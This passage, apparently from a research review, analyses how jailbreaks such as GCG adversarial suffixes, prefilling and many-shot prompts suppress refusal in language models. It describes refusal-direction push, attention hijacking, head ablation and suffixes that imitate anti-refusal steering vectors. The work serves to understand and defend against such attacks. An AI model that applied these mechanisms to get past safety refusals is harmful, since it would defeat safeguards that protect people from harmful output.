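These experiments show which connection the suffix acts through, but not whether it works by drawing attention away from the request or by adding content of its own. Blocking attention to the suffix sets $Z_{\text{suffix}}$ to zero. In the made-up example, this returns the request's share to 75% and removes everything the head copied from the suffix. In the identity, $w$ returns to 1 and $b$ disappears. Either change could restore refusal. The task view predicts the same result, because a suffix that set a task would have to use the same connection.

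An experiment could separate the effect of distraction from the effect of the suffix's content. Researchers could leave the attention weights unchanged but zero out what the attention heads copy from the suffix. If the jailbreak still worked, distraction alone would be enough to cause it. They could also restore the request's usual share of attention while keeping the suffix's contribution, which would test whether the content alone is enough.

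### The dominance score

Attention weights are an imperfect measure of influence. A head may give a token 60% of its attention but copy only a short vector from it, which changes the output little. Contributions from different heads can also cancel out. Ben-Tov and colleagues therefore measured influence with a dominance score, which uses both the attention weights and the vectors that the heads copy.

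The score starts from the vector $Y_{i\to j}^{(l,h)}$ that head $h$ in layer $l$ copies from position $i$ to position $j$. Take $j$ to be a template token. The total output of attention at that position is the sum over all heads and all earlier positions,

$$Y_j^{(l)} = \sum_h \sum_{i \le j} Y_{i\to j}^{(l,h)}.$$

Since this is a sum, it splits exactly into the contributions of the different parts of the prompt. The contribution of the suffix $S$ is

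$$Y_{S\to j}^{(l)} = \sum_h \sum_{i \in S} Y_{i\to j}^{(l,h)}.$$

The length of this vector alone would be misleading, because part of it may point in a direction that other contributions cancel. The dominance score therefore counts how far the suffix's contribution points the same way as the total. Leaving scaling aside, it is the dot product

$$D_S^{(l)} = \big\langle Y_{S\to j}^{(l)},\; Y_j^{(l)} \big\rangle.$$

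Suppose the suffix contributes the vector (4, 1), the request contributes (0, 2) and nothing else contributes. The total is (4, 3). The dot products with the total are 19 for the suffix and 6 for the request. They add up to 25, the squared length of the total, so the suffix accounts for 76% of the output and the request for 24%. A part's score can be negative if its contribution mostly opposes the total.

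GCG suffixes reached more than 1.5 times the dominance of other suffixes. This fits the 2024 finding that an adversarial suffix draws more attention than random text, and extends it from attention weights to what the attention heads add to the residual stream. The effect is therefore less likely to result simply from adding text after the request.

Ben-Tov and colleagues acknowledge that the dominance score measures how much the suffix contributes at the template tokens, but not what it contributes. Two suffixes could have the same score even if one added an instruction to answer in numbered points and the other only cancelled the refusal signal, so high dominance is compatible with both the task view and the attention view.

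### Dominance and universality

Dominance also helps to explain why some suffixes work on many requests. Ben-Tov and colleagues compared 350 suffixes and found that those with higher dominance at layer 20 tended to be more universal, with a correlation of $\rho = 0.55$. They also showed that strengthening a suffix's hijacking effect could increase its universality, in some cases fivefold. This is stronger evidence than the correlation, because a third property that happened to accompany dominance would explain it less easily. Suppressing the hijacking effect at least halved the success rate.

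The identity $u = w\,u' + b$ suggests why the two should be related. $u'$ depends on the request, while $b$ comes from the suffix, which is the same string every time. If $w$ is 0.9, the head's output varies a great deal from one request to the next, but if $w$ is 0.1, the output is mostly $b$, so a suffix that works on one request is likely to have a similar effect on others. The suffix's tokens can also attend to the request, so $b$ varies somewhat too, but probably much less than $u'$.

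Dominance explains why a suffix has a consistent effect across requests, but not why that effect is a successful jailbreak. A suffix could dominate the template tokens on every request without stopping the model from refusing. The correlation of 0.55 allows for such cases, since it means dominance accounts for only about 30% of the variation in universality. What the suffix contributes to those tokens is an obvious candidate for explaining much of the rest.

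Strong dominance may also weaken the attack, because the reply may lose its connection to the request if the template tokens take almost all their information from the suffix. This could explain why one universal suffix led Qwen2.5-14B to answer on unrelated subjects, although no one has reported dominance scores for that case. In a working jailbreak, the reply tokens can still attend to the request directly, and heads that don't contribute to refusal may continue to attend to it.

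### Whether distraction is enough

Several results from 2026 suggest that a suffix's effect depends on what the heads copy from it as well as on how much attention it draws. If the suffix only distracted the heads, the copied content should not matter.

*Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (Yin, Han and Li, 2026) compared harmful requests that a model refused with attacked versions of the same requests that it answered. Few attacks succeeded, so about 10,000 attempts produced only 378 pairs for Llama 2 7B and 176 for Llama-3-8B. The attacks included GCG and methods that use readable text.

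They traced the refusal direction back through the layers to estimate how much each head contributed to it. About 20 heads in each model contributed much less under attack, and most of these were in the first four layers. Nearly as many contributed more under attack, mainly in the middle layers. To find the source of these changes, the researchers divided each head's contribution among the tokens of the prompt. The score for token $k$ was

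$$z_k = A_k \cdot \frac{\langle v_k, r\rangle - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $A_k$ is the attention that the token receives, $v_k$ is what the head reads from it and $r$ is the refusal direction translated into the head's own coordinates. The terms $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation on harmless prompts. Since the attention weights sum to one, the token scores add up to the head's total.

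In the heads that lost signal, the attack text had a median score of about −1.5, while the tokens of the harmful request scored close to zero. Zero is the average for harmless prompts. Neutral attack text that only took attention from the request would bring these heads down to about zero. A score well below zero suggests that these heads copied something that counted against refusal. In the heads that gained signal, the same attack text scored about +1.5. Attention shares alone can't explain why the same text would lower the signal in some heads and raise it in others.

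Yin and colleagues sorted the heads by whether their contribution fell or rose, so the opposite signs are partly a result of the selection. Their finding that the difference came from the attack text rather than the request is more informative. The data also mix several kinds of attack, so the scores may not be typical of GCG suffixes.

Subtracting the refusal component from the outputs of eight attention heads that had lost signal imitated the suffix's effect without any attack text. Llama-3-8B then answered 95.0% of the harmful requests it would otherwise have refused, and Llama 2 7B answered 81.6%. With the same change to about 20 random heads, the models answered only 4.0% and 10.2%, respectively.

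Srivastava and Panda got a very different result when they set the outputs of attention heads to zero. They chose heads by how much attention the reply gave to the system prompt through them, then removed up to 20 at once in Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Each model then answered at most one of the 39 to 50 requests it had previously refused. By contrast, adversarial tokens designed to draw attention in the layers with many such heads broke refusal on 36% of 200 requests to Mistral-7B and 30% to Llama-3-8B, but only 1% to Gemma-2-9B.

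Setting a head's output to zero removes everything it would have read from the system prompt, which is more than distraction could remove. If losing that information broke refusal, this ablation should have worked at least as well as the attack. Srivastava and Panda conclude that other parts of the model can compensate for a missing head but not for one that passes on a corrupted signal.

The comparison has weaknesses. The adversarial tokens could affect every head in the model, while the ablation changed only the selected ones, so the attack may have worked through other heads. The two teams also selected heads differently. Yin and colleagues measured each head's contribution to refusal, which is more likely to find heads that matter for refusal than the other team's measure, attention to the system prompt. Still, subtracting the refusal component makes a head write against refusal, whereas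 setting its output to zero only removes its contribution, and this difference could account for much of the contrast.

*LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks* (2026) found that the tokens of adversarial suffixes tended to become attention sinks, which are tokens that draw far more attention than others, as punctuation and the marker at the start of a prompt often do. Strengthening the sinks' influence increased attack success by up to 276%, and weakening it reduced success by up to 84%. The sinks also changed the residual stream along the refusal direction, and these changes built up from layer to layer until they suppressed the refusal signal. The sinks were therefore not pure distractions, which would draw attention and contribute almost nothing.

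The concept vectors of Scherbakov and colleagues also suggest that the suffix has content. At the last template token, GCG suffixes moved the activations towards concepts such as gaming a preference model and pursuing proxy objectives, as well as producing harmful content. But each vector contrasts two opposed concepts, so a suffix that only distracted the model and weakened its safe response could also appear to shift the activations towards the harmful side.

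The evidence therefore favours a combined account, in which the suffix draws attention and, through that attention, adds content that suppresses refusal. A vector that points against the refusal direction would be enough, even if it didn't represent a task, and the model would then answer the request as it answers any other.

### Adversarial tokens in other positions

The attention view is easiest to apply when the adversarial tokens come last, just before the template tokens. Attacks that place them elsewhere test how general the view is. The template tokens can attend to everything before them, so the arithmetic doesn't depend on where the adversarial tokens are. But the position of the adversarial tokens does determine which other tokens they can influence.

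Eddoubi and colleagues used GCG to find prefixes, which come before the request, and these worked about as well as suffixes overall. Prefixes succeeded on 60% of requests and suffixes on 45% for Qwen2.5, compared with 71% and 94% for Mistral and 35% and 40% for Llama 2.

In successful suffix attacks on Llama 2, the reply gave more attention to the adversarial tokens than to the request in the later layers. In successful prefix attacks, however, most layers continued to give more attention to the request. The other four models showed the same trend. This suggests that a jailbreak can succeed without drawing attention away from the request in the later layers.

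The early layers did attend more to the prefix, which suggests another way it could work. Tokens in the request can attend to a prefix that comes before them, so the prefix can change the activations at the request's positions. Later heads may then attend to the request as usual but read altered activations there. A suffix can't do this because it comes after the request. Eddoubi and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they recommend combining attention measurements with others, such as the refusal direction.

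Their measure may also understate the attention that a prefix receives. They averaged over tokens, so a long prefix can have a low average but a large total. For example, if each of a request's 10 tokens received 3% of the attention and each of a prefix's 20 tokens received 2%, the prefix would have the lower average but the larger total (40% versus 30%). They also measured attention from the words of the reply instead of the template tokens, where Ben-Tov and colleagues found the critical connection.

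Hu and colleagues measured the total attention to the request from the last token of the prompt. They found that the request received less attention under attack, even when the attack text came before it. One of their attacks, many-shot jailbreaking, fills the start of the prompt with examples of a model answering harmful questions. Another, AutoDAN, surrounds the request with readable text. The researchers replaced varying proportions of the attack text with the letter "x". The more of the original text they kept, the more often the attack succeeded and the less attention the request received. This fits the attention view, but it is again a correlation, because replacing the text also removed the meaning of the examples.

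Srivastava and Panda placed adversarial tokens between the system prompt and the request. In one example from Mistral-7B, an attention head gave 76% of its attention to the system prompt without these tokens, and 74% to the tokens once they were added. The tokens drew this head's attention away from the operator's instructions rather than from the request. The effect of such a shift on refusal depends on the model. In Gemma-2-9B, attention to the system prompt fell by an average of 45.8% in the targeted layers, but the model still almost always refused.

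*SlotGCG* (Jeong, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) found in a pilot with 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B that the end of the prompt was never the most effective position for adversarial tokens, but that positions that drew more attention from the template tokens tended to work better. Attention from the template tokens therefore seems to matter even when the adversarial tokens are not a suffix.

Repeating the knockout experiments with prefixes would help show how far this account applies beyond suffixes. If blocking attention from the template tokens to the prefix restored refusal, prefixes would work much as suffixes do. If only blocking attention from the request to the prefix restored refusal, a jailbreak could succeed by changing how the model represents the request, without drawing the template tokens' attention away from it.

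## The view that refusal loses to the habit of continuing text

Before any safety training, a language model learns to predict the next word in huge amounts of text, and so learns to keep a text consistent. A reply that opens with "Sure, here is" usually goes on to help. Some researchers explain jailbreaks by this habit. The model learns to refuse in later training, and refusal has to overcome the habit whenever a harmful request arrives. On this view, a suffix would only need to make the model more likely to start with a helpful opening, which it would then tend to continue. The suffix would not need to set a new task or draw attention away from the request.

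### Shallow safety alignment

The habit matters most if safety training affects only the start of a reply. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that this is the case and call it shallow safety alignment. The probability that a model gives a harmful answer $h$ to a request $x$ is a product,

$$P(h \mid x) = P(h_1 \mid x)\; P(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1),$$

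where $h_1$ is the answer's first token and $h_{>1}$ is the rest. Training can make the product tiny by lowering only the first factor. Suppose the first factor is 0.001 and the second is 0.9. The model almost never gives the answer by itself, but if something makes it write the first token, it completes the answer nine times out of ten.

Qi and colleagues compared the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with their base versions, which have had no safety training. They paired 330 harmful requests with harmful answers and measured how much the two versions' predictions differed at each token of an answer. The difference was much larger at the first few tokens than later.

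The opening also had a large effect on the base models. Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when the researchers started its reply with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. These models had never learned to refuse harmful requests, so they probably declined because a refusal is the natural way to continue an apology.

Prefilling, or writing the start of a model's reply for it, can also break refusal. When the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the chat version of Llama 2 completed it harmfully in 42.1% of cases. With 40 tokens, the rate was 57.0%. The judge, GPT-4, counted only replies with the highest harmfulness score, so some of the rest may have been partly harmful. Even so, an affirmative opening does not guarantee a harmful answer.

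Qi and colleagues suggest that ordinary training methods produce this weakness. People who write example replies don't begin a harmful answer and then refuse. Reinforcement learning scores only replies that the model itself writes, and a model that has learned to open with a refusal seldom gets far enough into a harmful answer to be penalised. The researchers therefore fine-tuned Llama 2 on artificial replies that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals:

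| Attack on Llama 2 7B | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG suffixes, HEx-PHI requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG suffixes, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |

They searched for new suffixes against each version of the model and averaged the success rates of the best three of ten searches. The average fell by half or more after the fine-tuning, which suggests that many suffix jailbreaks rely on shallow alignment. But about half of the safety examples in the fine-tuning were ordinary refusals with no harmful opening, and these could also have made the model refuse more firmly from the start of its response.

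The fine-tuning almost eliminated prefilling attacks, but suffixes still succeeded on nearly one request in five, which is harder for this view to explain. The suffixes probably do more than produce an affirmative opening, as Ben-Tov and colleagues' knockout experiment also suggests.

*ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current models as shallowly aligned, but cites the 2024 paper as its evidence. It presents a training method in which the model assesses a request and reaches a decision before answering. The trained model differs from an unaligned one throughout the assessment, most of all near the decision. Shallow alignment therefore seems to depend on how developers train a model.

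A shallowly aligned model may still recognise harm later in a reply. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the tokens that normally open a model's turn at various points within its replies. A linear probe could distinguish harmful from harmless replies at these tokens, and the distinction became clearer deeper into the reply. The signal was much weaker at the ordinary reply tokens. A model can therefore have information that its answer is harmful and still keep writing it, as one would expect if the habit of continuing text overrides refusal.

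### How a supplied opening keeps its effect

In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), researchers stopped the early tokens of the reply from attending to its prefilled opening. Refusals rose from 3% to 24%, compared with 1% in a control that removed a similar amount of attention elsewhere.

Blocking this attention made compliance less likely in both the chat model and its base version, so the opening seems to work mainly through a general mechanism that exists without safety training. But the chat model shifted about eight times as much of the freed probability to refusal words as the base model did. Safety training had added a tendency to refuse, which became visible once the opening had less influence.

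The experiment tests only how compliance continues, because the first new token depends on the opening's last position, which the researchers left unchanged. Most replies still contained no refusal, so direct attention to the opening is only part of the explanation.

### Continuation heads and safety heads

If refusal competes with continuation, different attention heads might support each. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* looked for such heads in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B, using a readable phrase that invites a step-by-step answer. The models usually refused when the phrase came at the end of the user's message, but complied much more often when it came after the message, at the start of the model's reply. Placing the phrase there is a form of prefilling.

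To find the heads responsible, the researchers used path patching, a kind of activation patching that here swaps the output of one head at a time between the two prompts. Let $P_{\text{ref}}$ be the model's next-token predictions on the prompt it refuses, $P_{\text{jail}}$ its predictions on the jailbreak prompt, and $P_{\text{patch}}$ its predictions after the swap. A head's score is

$$\Delta = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, P_{\text{jail}}) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, P_{\text{patch}}),$$

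where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far two sets of predictions differ. If the jailbreak moves the predictions 2.0 away from refusal and swapping one head brings them back to 1.5, that head scores 0.5. This works if the head's output from the refused prompt goes into the jailbreak run. The paper describes the swap in the opposite direction, which would give the highest scores to heads that have no effect. The description may simply be wrong, and the ablations provide a separate check on the heads.

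The researchers set the outputs of the ten highest-scoring heads to zero, one head at a time, and sorted the heads by the result. If attack success rose, they called the head a safety head. If it fell, they called it a continuation head. They then removed up to three heads of each kind together. With three heads removed, the success rates for Llama-2-7B-Chat were:

| Requests | All heads intact | Without safety heads | Without continuation heads | Without random heads |
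|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 16.0% | 34.0% | 11.2% | 15.6% |
| JailbreakBench | 26.0% | 38.0% | 20.0% | 25.0% |
| MaliciousInstruct | 58.0% | 75.0% | 44.0% | 58.0% |

Removing random heads made almost no difference, so the continuation heads do affect the outcome. But without them, the attack kept at least 70% of its original success rate on all three sets of requests, so other parts of the model must also support the jailbreak.

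Strengthening the heads had larger effects. When the researchers multiplied the outputs of three continuation heads by five, attack success on AdvBench rose from 16.0% to 64.2%. Doing the same to three safety heads reduced it to 4.4%. The researchers used this contrast to develop a defence called head competition steering. However, amplified heads may have a larger effect than they do in a normal run.

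The name "continuation head" also goes beyond the evidence. The researchers chose these heads because removing them made the jailbreak less successful, so a head that helps the model follow instructions could get the same label. To show that the heads contribute to a general habit of continuing text, researchers would have to remove them and measure how well the model continues harmless passages.

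The safety heads in Llama 2 seem to help it recognise harm, whereas those in Qwen2.5 mainly support the refusal itself. In a separate test of whether the models could identify harmful requests, removing the safety heads reduced Llama 2's detection rate from 89.0% to 51.5%, while Qwen2.5's stayed at 97.1%. In Llama 2, some apparent cases of refusal losing to the habit of continuing text could therefore be failures to recognise the request as harmful.

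The replies in these experiments were at most 32 tokens long, and GPT-4 judged whether they gave harmful help. Thirty-two tokens are usually enough to show whether a refusal has begun, but too few to show whether the model would finish a harmful answer. A model can also refuse while continuing the text. In one of the paper's examples, Llama 2 continued the supplied phrase grammatically, but with a warning that the request was unethical.

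Unlike this attack, an optimised suffix works from inside the user's message, where the readable phrase usually failed. If it uses the same competition, it must do so without giving the model the start of a reply to continue. The researchers left adversarial suffixes to future work, so no result in the paper shows that such suffixes depend on these heads.

### A model of how evidence adds up

A more general version of this view treats the competition as a matter of evidence. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026), a model starts with a low probability of some behaviour, and both examples and steering can raise it. The formula uses log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which are zero when the probability $p$ is 50% and negative when it is lower:

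$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a\,m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}.$$

Here $b$ is the starting log-odds, before any examples or steering, and $N$ is the number of examples. $\gamma$ sets how much the examples count, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, makes each further example count for less. The steering vector has strength $m$, which $a$ converts into log-odds. Steering shifts the starting log-odds by a fixed amount, and the examples add evidence to that.

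Suppose, with made-up numbers, that $b = -8$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, so the examples contribute $\sqrt{N}$. The last column adds steering worth 4 units:

| Examples | Contribution of examples | Probability without steering | Probability with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.03% | 1.8% |
| 16 | 4 | 1.8% | 50% |
| 36 | 6 | 12% | 88% |
| 64 | 8 | 50% | 98% |
| 100 | 10 | 88% | 99.8% |

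Without steering, the first 16 examples seem to do almost nothing. Between 36 and 100 examples, the probability jumps from 12% to 88%. The evidence grows gradually throughout, but the same change in log-odds has a much larger effect on the probability near 50% than near zero. The behaviour becomes more likely than not at

$$N^* = \left(-\frac{a\,m+b}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)},$$

which is $8^2 = 64$ examples without steering and $4^2 = 16$ with it. A model could thus appear safe over a wide range of prompts and then change its behaviour after a small addition.

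Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and on Llama-3.1-70B. The prompts contained up to 128 yes-or-no questions with answers that fit a persona, such as a narcissist, and the researchers measured whether the model's answer to the next question also fit. They fitted the four constants to the results at some steering strengths, then used them to predict the results at others. For Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation between predicted and measured probabilities was 0.98.

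The formula fits impressively well, but the researchers built in the diminishing effect of examples, which they took from earlier studies. The more informative finding is that the effects of examples and steering add up in log-odds. This holds only within limits, because very strong steering pushed the answers towards chance. The formula also describes averages over many prompts and mostly concerns choices between two answers, which are far simpler than a harmful reply of several paragraphs.

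### Many-shot jailbreaking as a test

The clearest case of examples overcoming refusal is many-shot jailbreaking, which fills a long prompt with invented exchanges where an assistant answers harmful requests. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), Anil, Durmus and colleagues reported that the attack's success rate on requests for deceptive content rose from 0.4% with one example to 72.7% with 205 when tested on Claude 2.0, a model released in 2023.

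They found that the average log-probability of a harmful answer follows a power law,

$$-\mathbb{E}\,[\log P(\text{harmful answer} \mid n \text{ examples})] = C n^{-\beta} + K,$$

where $C$ sets the starting level, $\beta$ sets how quickly the examples take effect and $K$ is a lower limit. With $C = 8$, $\beta = 0.5$ and $K = 0$, for instance, the left side is 8 with one example, 4 with four and 2 with 16. Each fourfold increase in examples halves it.

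Performance on harmless tasks, such as trivia and logic questions, also followed power laws. This suggests that many-shot jailbreaking uses the same in-context learning that makes examples useful in harmless tasks, and it supports the idea that an ordinary ability of the model can override refusal.

The power law doesn't show whether that ability is continuing a pattern or setting a task. Anil and colleagues analysed a simplified model in which one attention head averages a vector from each example, much as in research on task vectors and function vectors. The average becomes less noisy as examples accumulate, and the expected success rate approaches its limit with an error proportional to $1/n$, which is also a power law. Both views can therefore explain the result.

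In the Claude experiments, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning lowered $b$ in the log-odds formula, which made harmful answers less likely at the start. They barely changed $\beta$, so further examples had much the same effect as before, and enough of them could still overcome the training.

In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) got a different result with Llama-3.1-8B. They fine-tuned it on harmless conversations and on many-shot attacks that ended in appropriate replies. After this training, adding more examples to an attack raised the probability of a harmful answer less, and in some tests not at all. One possible reason is that their training prompts contained 8 to 65 examples, whereas the targeted training in the earlier study used at most ten. The model could still learn a harmless task from examples, so safety training can apparently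 weaken the effect of harmful examples without removing in-context learning as a whole.

### Applying the model to a suffix without examples

A short, meaningless suffix contains no examples, so it adds nothing to $N$. To include it in the formula, one has to add a term $s$ for the suffix itself:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a\,m + b + s + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}.$$

The formula explains little by itself, because any successful attack raises the log-odds of a harmful answer. It becomes testable if $s$ stays the same when the examples, the steering or the request change.

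Anil and colleagues came closest to testing this with examples. They added a GCG suffix to every request in a many-shot prompt, including the final one. The suffix made harmful answers far more likely when there were no examples, but had much less effect when there were many. This counts against a constant $s$, although the researchers suspected that the suffix worked only in certain positions. In a second experiment, they optimised a suffix for the final request of a prompt that already contained examples. Its effect did not depend strongly on the number of examples, which fits a constant shift better. Both experiments measured the probability of particular harmful answers, which can change differently from the probability that the model complies at all.

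Steering would test this more directly. If a request has $b = -8$ and a suffix adds 10, the log-odds are 2 and the model complies 88% of the time. Steering that subtracts 4 from the log-odds should reduce this to 12%, and the same steering should cancel as much of the suffix's effect on other requests. If the amount needed to do this varied widely and unpredictably between requests, the suffix could not be acting as a fixed shift.

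The formula also implies that suffixes, including universal ones, should work on a request whenever they work on one with a lower starting value. Suppose one request starts at −3 and another at −7. A suffix worth 5 units makes compliance likely only on the first, while a suffix worth 9 units makes it likely on both. No suffix should work on the second request but fail on the first. Researchers could check this in a large collection such as the one Ben-Tov and colleagues built. If different suffixes succeeded on largely unrelated sets of requests, a single number per suffix would not be enough to explain the results.

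A formula with only two outcomes also cannot account for replies on unrelated subjects, such as those Qwen2.5-14B produced in response to one universal suffix.

Even a constant shift would not show that the suffix acts through the habit of continuing text, since a suffix that only weakened the refusal signal could also produce one. To test whether it does, researchers would need to remove continuation heads during a suffix attack. The view predicts that the attack would succeed less often and that the model would become worse at continuing ordinary text. If removing the heads weakened prefilling attacks but not suffix attacks, the two would depend on different mechanisms.

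## Does the suffix add a task or only remove the refusal signal?

An adversarial suffix could make a model comply just by weakening its refusal signal, without adding a task. It is often hard to tell from the replies whether the suffix also added a task, because a model that has stopped refusing will usually do what the user asked, but the activations should differ between the two cases.

### Two suffixes with the same effect

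Suppose one axis measures how strongly the model represents refusal and another measures how strongly it represents the task "answer the user's question". In this made-up example, the model refuses whenever the refusal value is above 3.

| Prompt | Refusal | Task | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request alone | 5 | 0 | Refusal |
| Request with suffix A | 1 | 0 | Answer |
| Request with suffix B | 1 | 3 | Answer |
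| Request with suffix C | 5 | 3 | Refusal |

Suffixes A and B both lead to an answer, and a judge who saw only the replies could not tell the suffixes apart. But A changes the activation by (−4, 0), which only reduces the refusal signal, while B changes it by (−4, 3), which also adds a task. Suffix C sets the task without breaking refusal, like the poem suffix learned from harmless data, which left Llama 2's refusals intact.

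A real activation has thousands of dimensions, and nobody knows in advance which might represent a task. But researchers have an estimate of the refusal direction, so they can split a suffix's effect into the part along that direction and everything else.

### Suffix push and orthogonal shift

The largest study of this kind is by Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*. Let $a$ be the activation at the end of a request, $a'$ the activation when the request has a suffix, and $\hat{r}$ the refusal direction scaled to length one. Leaving scaling aside, the suffix push is the drop along the refusal direction,

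$$\Delta^{\text{push}} = \hat{r}^{\top}a - \hat{r}^{\top}a'.$$

The orthogonal shift is the length of the rest of the change,

$$\delta^{\perp} = \big\lVert (a' - \hat{r}\hat{r}^{\top}a') - (a - \hat{r}\hat{r}^{\top}a) \big\rVert.$$

In the example, suffix B has a push of 5 − 1 = 4 and an orthogonal shift of 3. Suffix A has the same push and no orthogonal shift.

The researchers made 10,000 GCG suffixes for each of four open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, running 100 searches for each of 100 harmful requests. They then tried every suffix on the other 99 requests, which gave 990,000 combinations per model. A language model judged the replies, and a human checker agreed with it on 98.65% of a sample of 2,000.

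They then used logistic regression to predict which combinations would succeed. The model gave each request and each suffix its own baseline, since some requests are easier to jailbreak and some suffixes are stronger. Each coefficient shows how much the log-odds of success change when a measure rises by one standard deviation. In the joint analysis, push and orthogonal shift were in the same regression, along with how strongly the request activated the refusal direction before the suffix was there:

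| Model | Push, alone | Push, jointly | Orthogonal shift, alone | Orthogonal shift, jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 2.59 | 3.05 | 1.44 | 0.29 |
| Vicuna-13B | 2.87 | 3.45 | 0.08 | −0.78 |
| Llama 2 7B | 3.56 | 3.61 | 2.54 | −0.28 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.28 | 1.06 | 1.06 | 0.53 |

Push predicted success in every model. In Qwen, its coefficient was 3.05, so one more standard deviation of push multiplied the odds of success by about 21. The joint effect of the orthogonal shift was smaller. It multiplied the odds by about 1.3 in Qwen and was negative in Vicuna and Llama 2.

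The change in Llama 2, from 2.54 to −0.28, suggests that the orthogonal shift predicted success there mainly because it tends to accompany push. A suffix that changes the activation a lot probably changes it in many directions, including the refusal direction.

The effect of the orthogonal shift varied even within one model. The regression also included products of the measures to test whether the effect of one depends on another. In Qwen, the product of push and orthogonal shift had a coefficient of −0.91. For a request of average refusal strength, more orthogonal shift slightly helped when the suffix had average push (0.29), but hurt when push was one standard deviation above average (0.29 − 0.91 = −0.62). Ball and colleagues advise against reading much into the signs of these terms.

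They also tested push and orthogonal shift by separately rewarding each in the search on Llama-3.2-1B. Rewarding push raised the average success rate from 1.4% to at most 2.1%, and rewarding orthogonal shift raised it from 1.5% to at most 2.7%. The second result is some evidence that changes outside the refusal direction can help, but it compares only 53 successes with 29, and the new suffixes may also have had more push.

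### Why the size of the shift is not enough

These results weaken the view that suffixes work by injecting a task. If success depended on a task outside the refusal direction, then among suffixes with the same push, those with a larger orthogonal shift should do better. In two of the four models, they did worse.

The results do not refute the view, because the orthogonal shift measures only the size of the change. Like the dominance score, it does not measure the content. Suppose a suffix adds 3 units along a task direction and 10 units of irrelevant change in other directions. Its orthogonal shift is $\sqrt{3^2 + 10^2} \approx 10.4$. A suffix that adds no task but 11 units of irrelevant change has a larger shift. If most of the shift is irrelevant, its size is weak evidence of whether a task is present, and a large irrelevant change might even damage the answer.

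The regression could also count a task's effect as push. If "answer the question" and "refuse" are partly opposite directions in the model, setting the task lowers the refusal value. It is also uncertain whether the axis represents refusal itself. Arditi and colleagues use "refusal direction" to describe what the vector does, and acknowledge that it could represent a concept such as harm or danger.

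Push, orthogonal shift, the request's refusal strength and their products accounted for 69% of the variation in Qwen but only 19% in Llama-3.2-1B. Including the separate baselines for requests and suffixes raised the figure for Llama-3.2-1B to 66%. Some property of individual requests and suffixes that these measures miss therefore matters a great deal in that model, and the content of the shift is one candidate.

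Whatever a suffix carries from one request to another is unlikely to be the subject of the request. In a separate regression, a suffix was slightly more likely to work on requests that resembled the one it was made for, but this similarity explained less than 5% of the variation in every model. What transfers seems to be fairly general, which is consistent with either a general task or a weaker refusal signal.

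### Suffixes that imitate steering vectors

Another approach is to start with a vector with a known effect and look for a suffix that reproduces it. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, a bachelor's thesis from ETH Zürich, did this with a task vector, which was the average difference between German and English text, and an anti-refusal vector, which was the refusal direction with its sign reversed.

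For each vector, the thesis recorded the activations at the chat template tokens while the vector was being added. A search similar to GCG then looked for a suffix that produced nearly the same activations with no vector. It was not rewarded for any particular words in the reply. The results for Gemma-2-2B were:

| Measure | Vector added directly | Suffix imitating the vector |
|---|---|---|
| Replies in German, 30 harmless prompts | 90.0% | 86.7% |
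| Replies without refusal phrases, 22 harmful requests | 81.8% | 90.9% |
| Harmful answers by the HarmBench classifier, same 22 requests | 50.0% | 27.3% |

The German suffixes worked almost as well as the vector, and they succeeded on at least 96% of the prompts in three other small models. A string found by search can therefore give a model an ordinary task through the same activations as a steering vector.

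The anti-refusal result looks much weaker, but the vector reached only 50% on the stricter judge at the best of four strengths, so a suffix that merely copied it could not be expected to do much better. The suffixes produced fewer harmful answers than the vector (six compared with 11), though a difference of five requests is uncertain.

The suffixes removed refusal phrases at least as well as the vector did, yet most of the replies were not harmful answers. A successful jailbreak may need something besides a weaker refusal signal, such as a task. But the thesis changed activations only at the template tokens, whereas Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction at every position and layer and got harmful answers far more often. The model may instead have become evasive later in its reply.

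Ordinary GCG suffixes, which the search had not tied to any vector, gave inconclusive results. In Gemma-2-2B, they got harmful answers to 13.6% of the requests, fewer than the imitating suffixes did. In Qwen3-1.7B, they got harmful answers to 50.0%, compared with 40.9% for the imitating suffixes. If ordinary suffixes regularly added a useful task that the anti-refusal vector lacks, one would expect them to do better in both models.

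When a larger model rewrote a universal German suffix as readable text partway through the search, the suffix's success on new prompts in Gemma-2-2B rose from 73.3% to as much as 96.7%. The same step did not improve anti-refusal suffixes on new requests. One possible reason is that "answer in German" is easy to put into words, while no instruction may express what anti-refusal suffixes do if they mainly weaken the refusal signal.

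### Whether the model still registers harm

A suffix could also lower the refusal signal indirectly, by making the model represent the request as harmless. If the model still represents the request as harmful, the suffix must act somewhere between that representation and the refusal. Either an added task that overrides refusal or a change that only cancels the refusal signal could act there.

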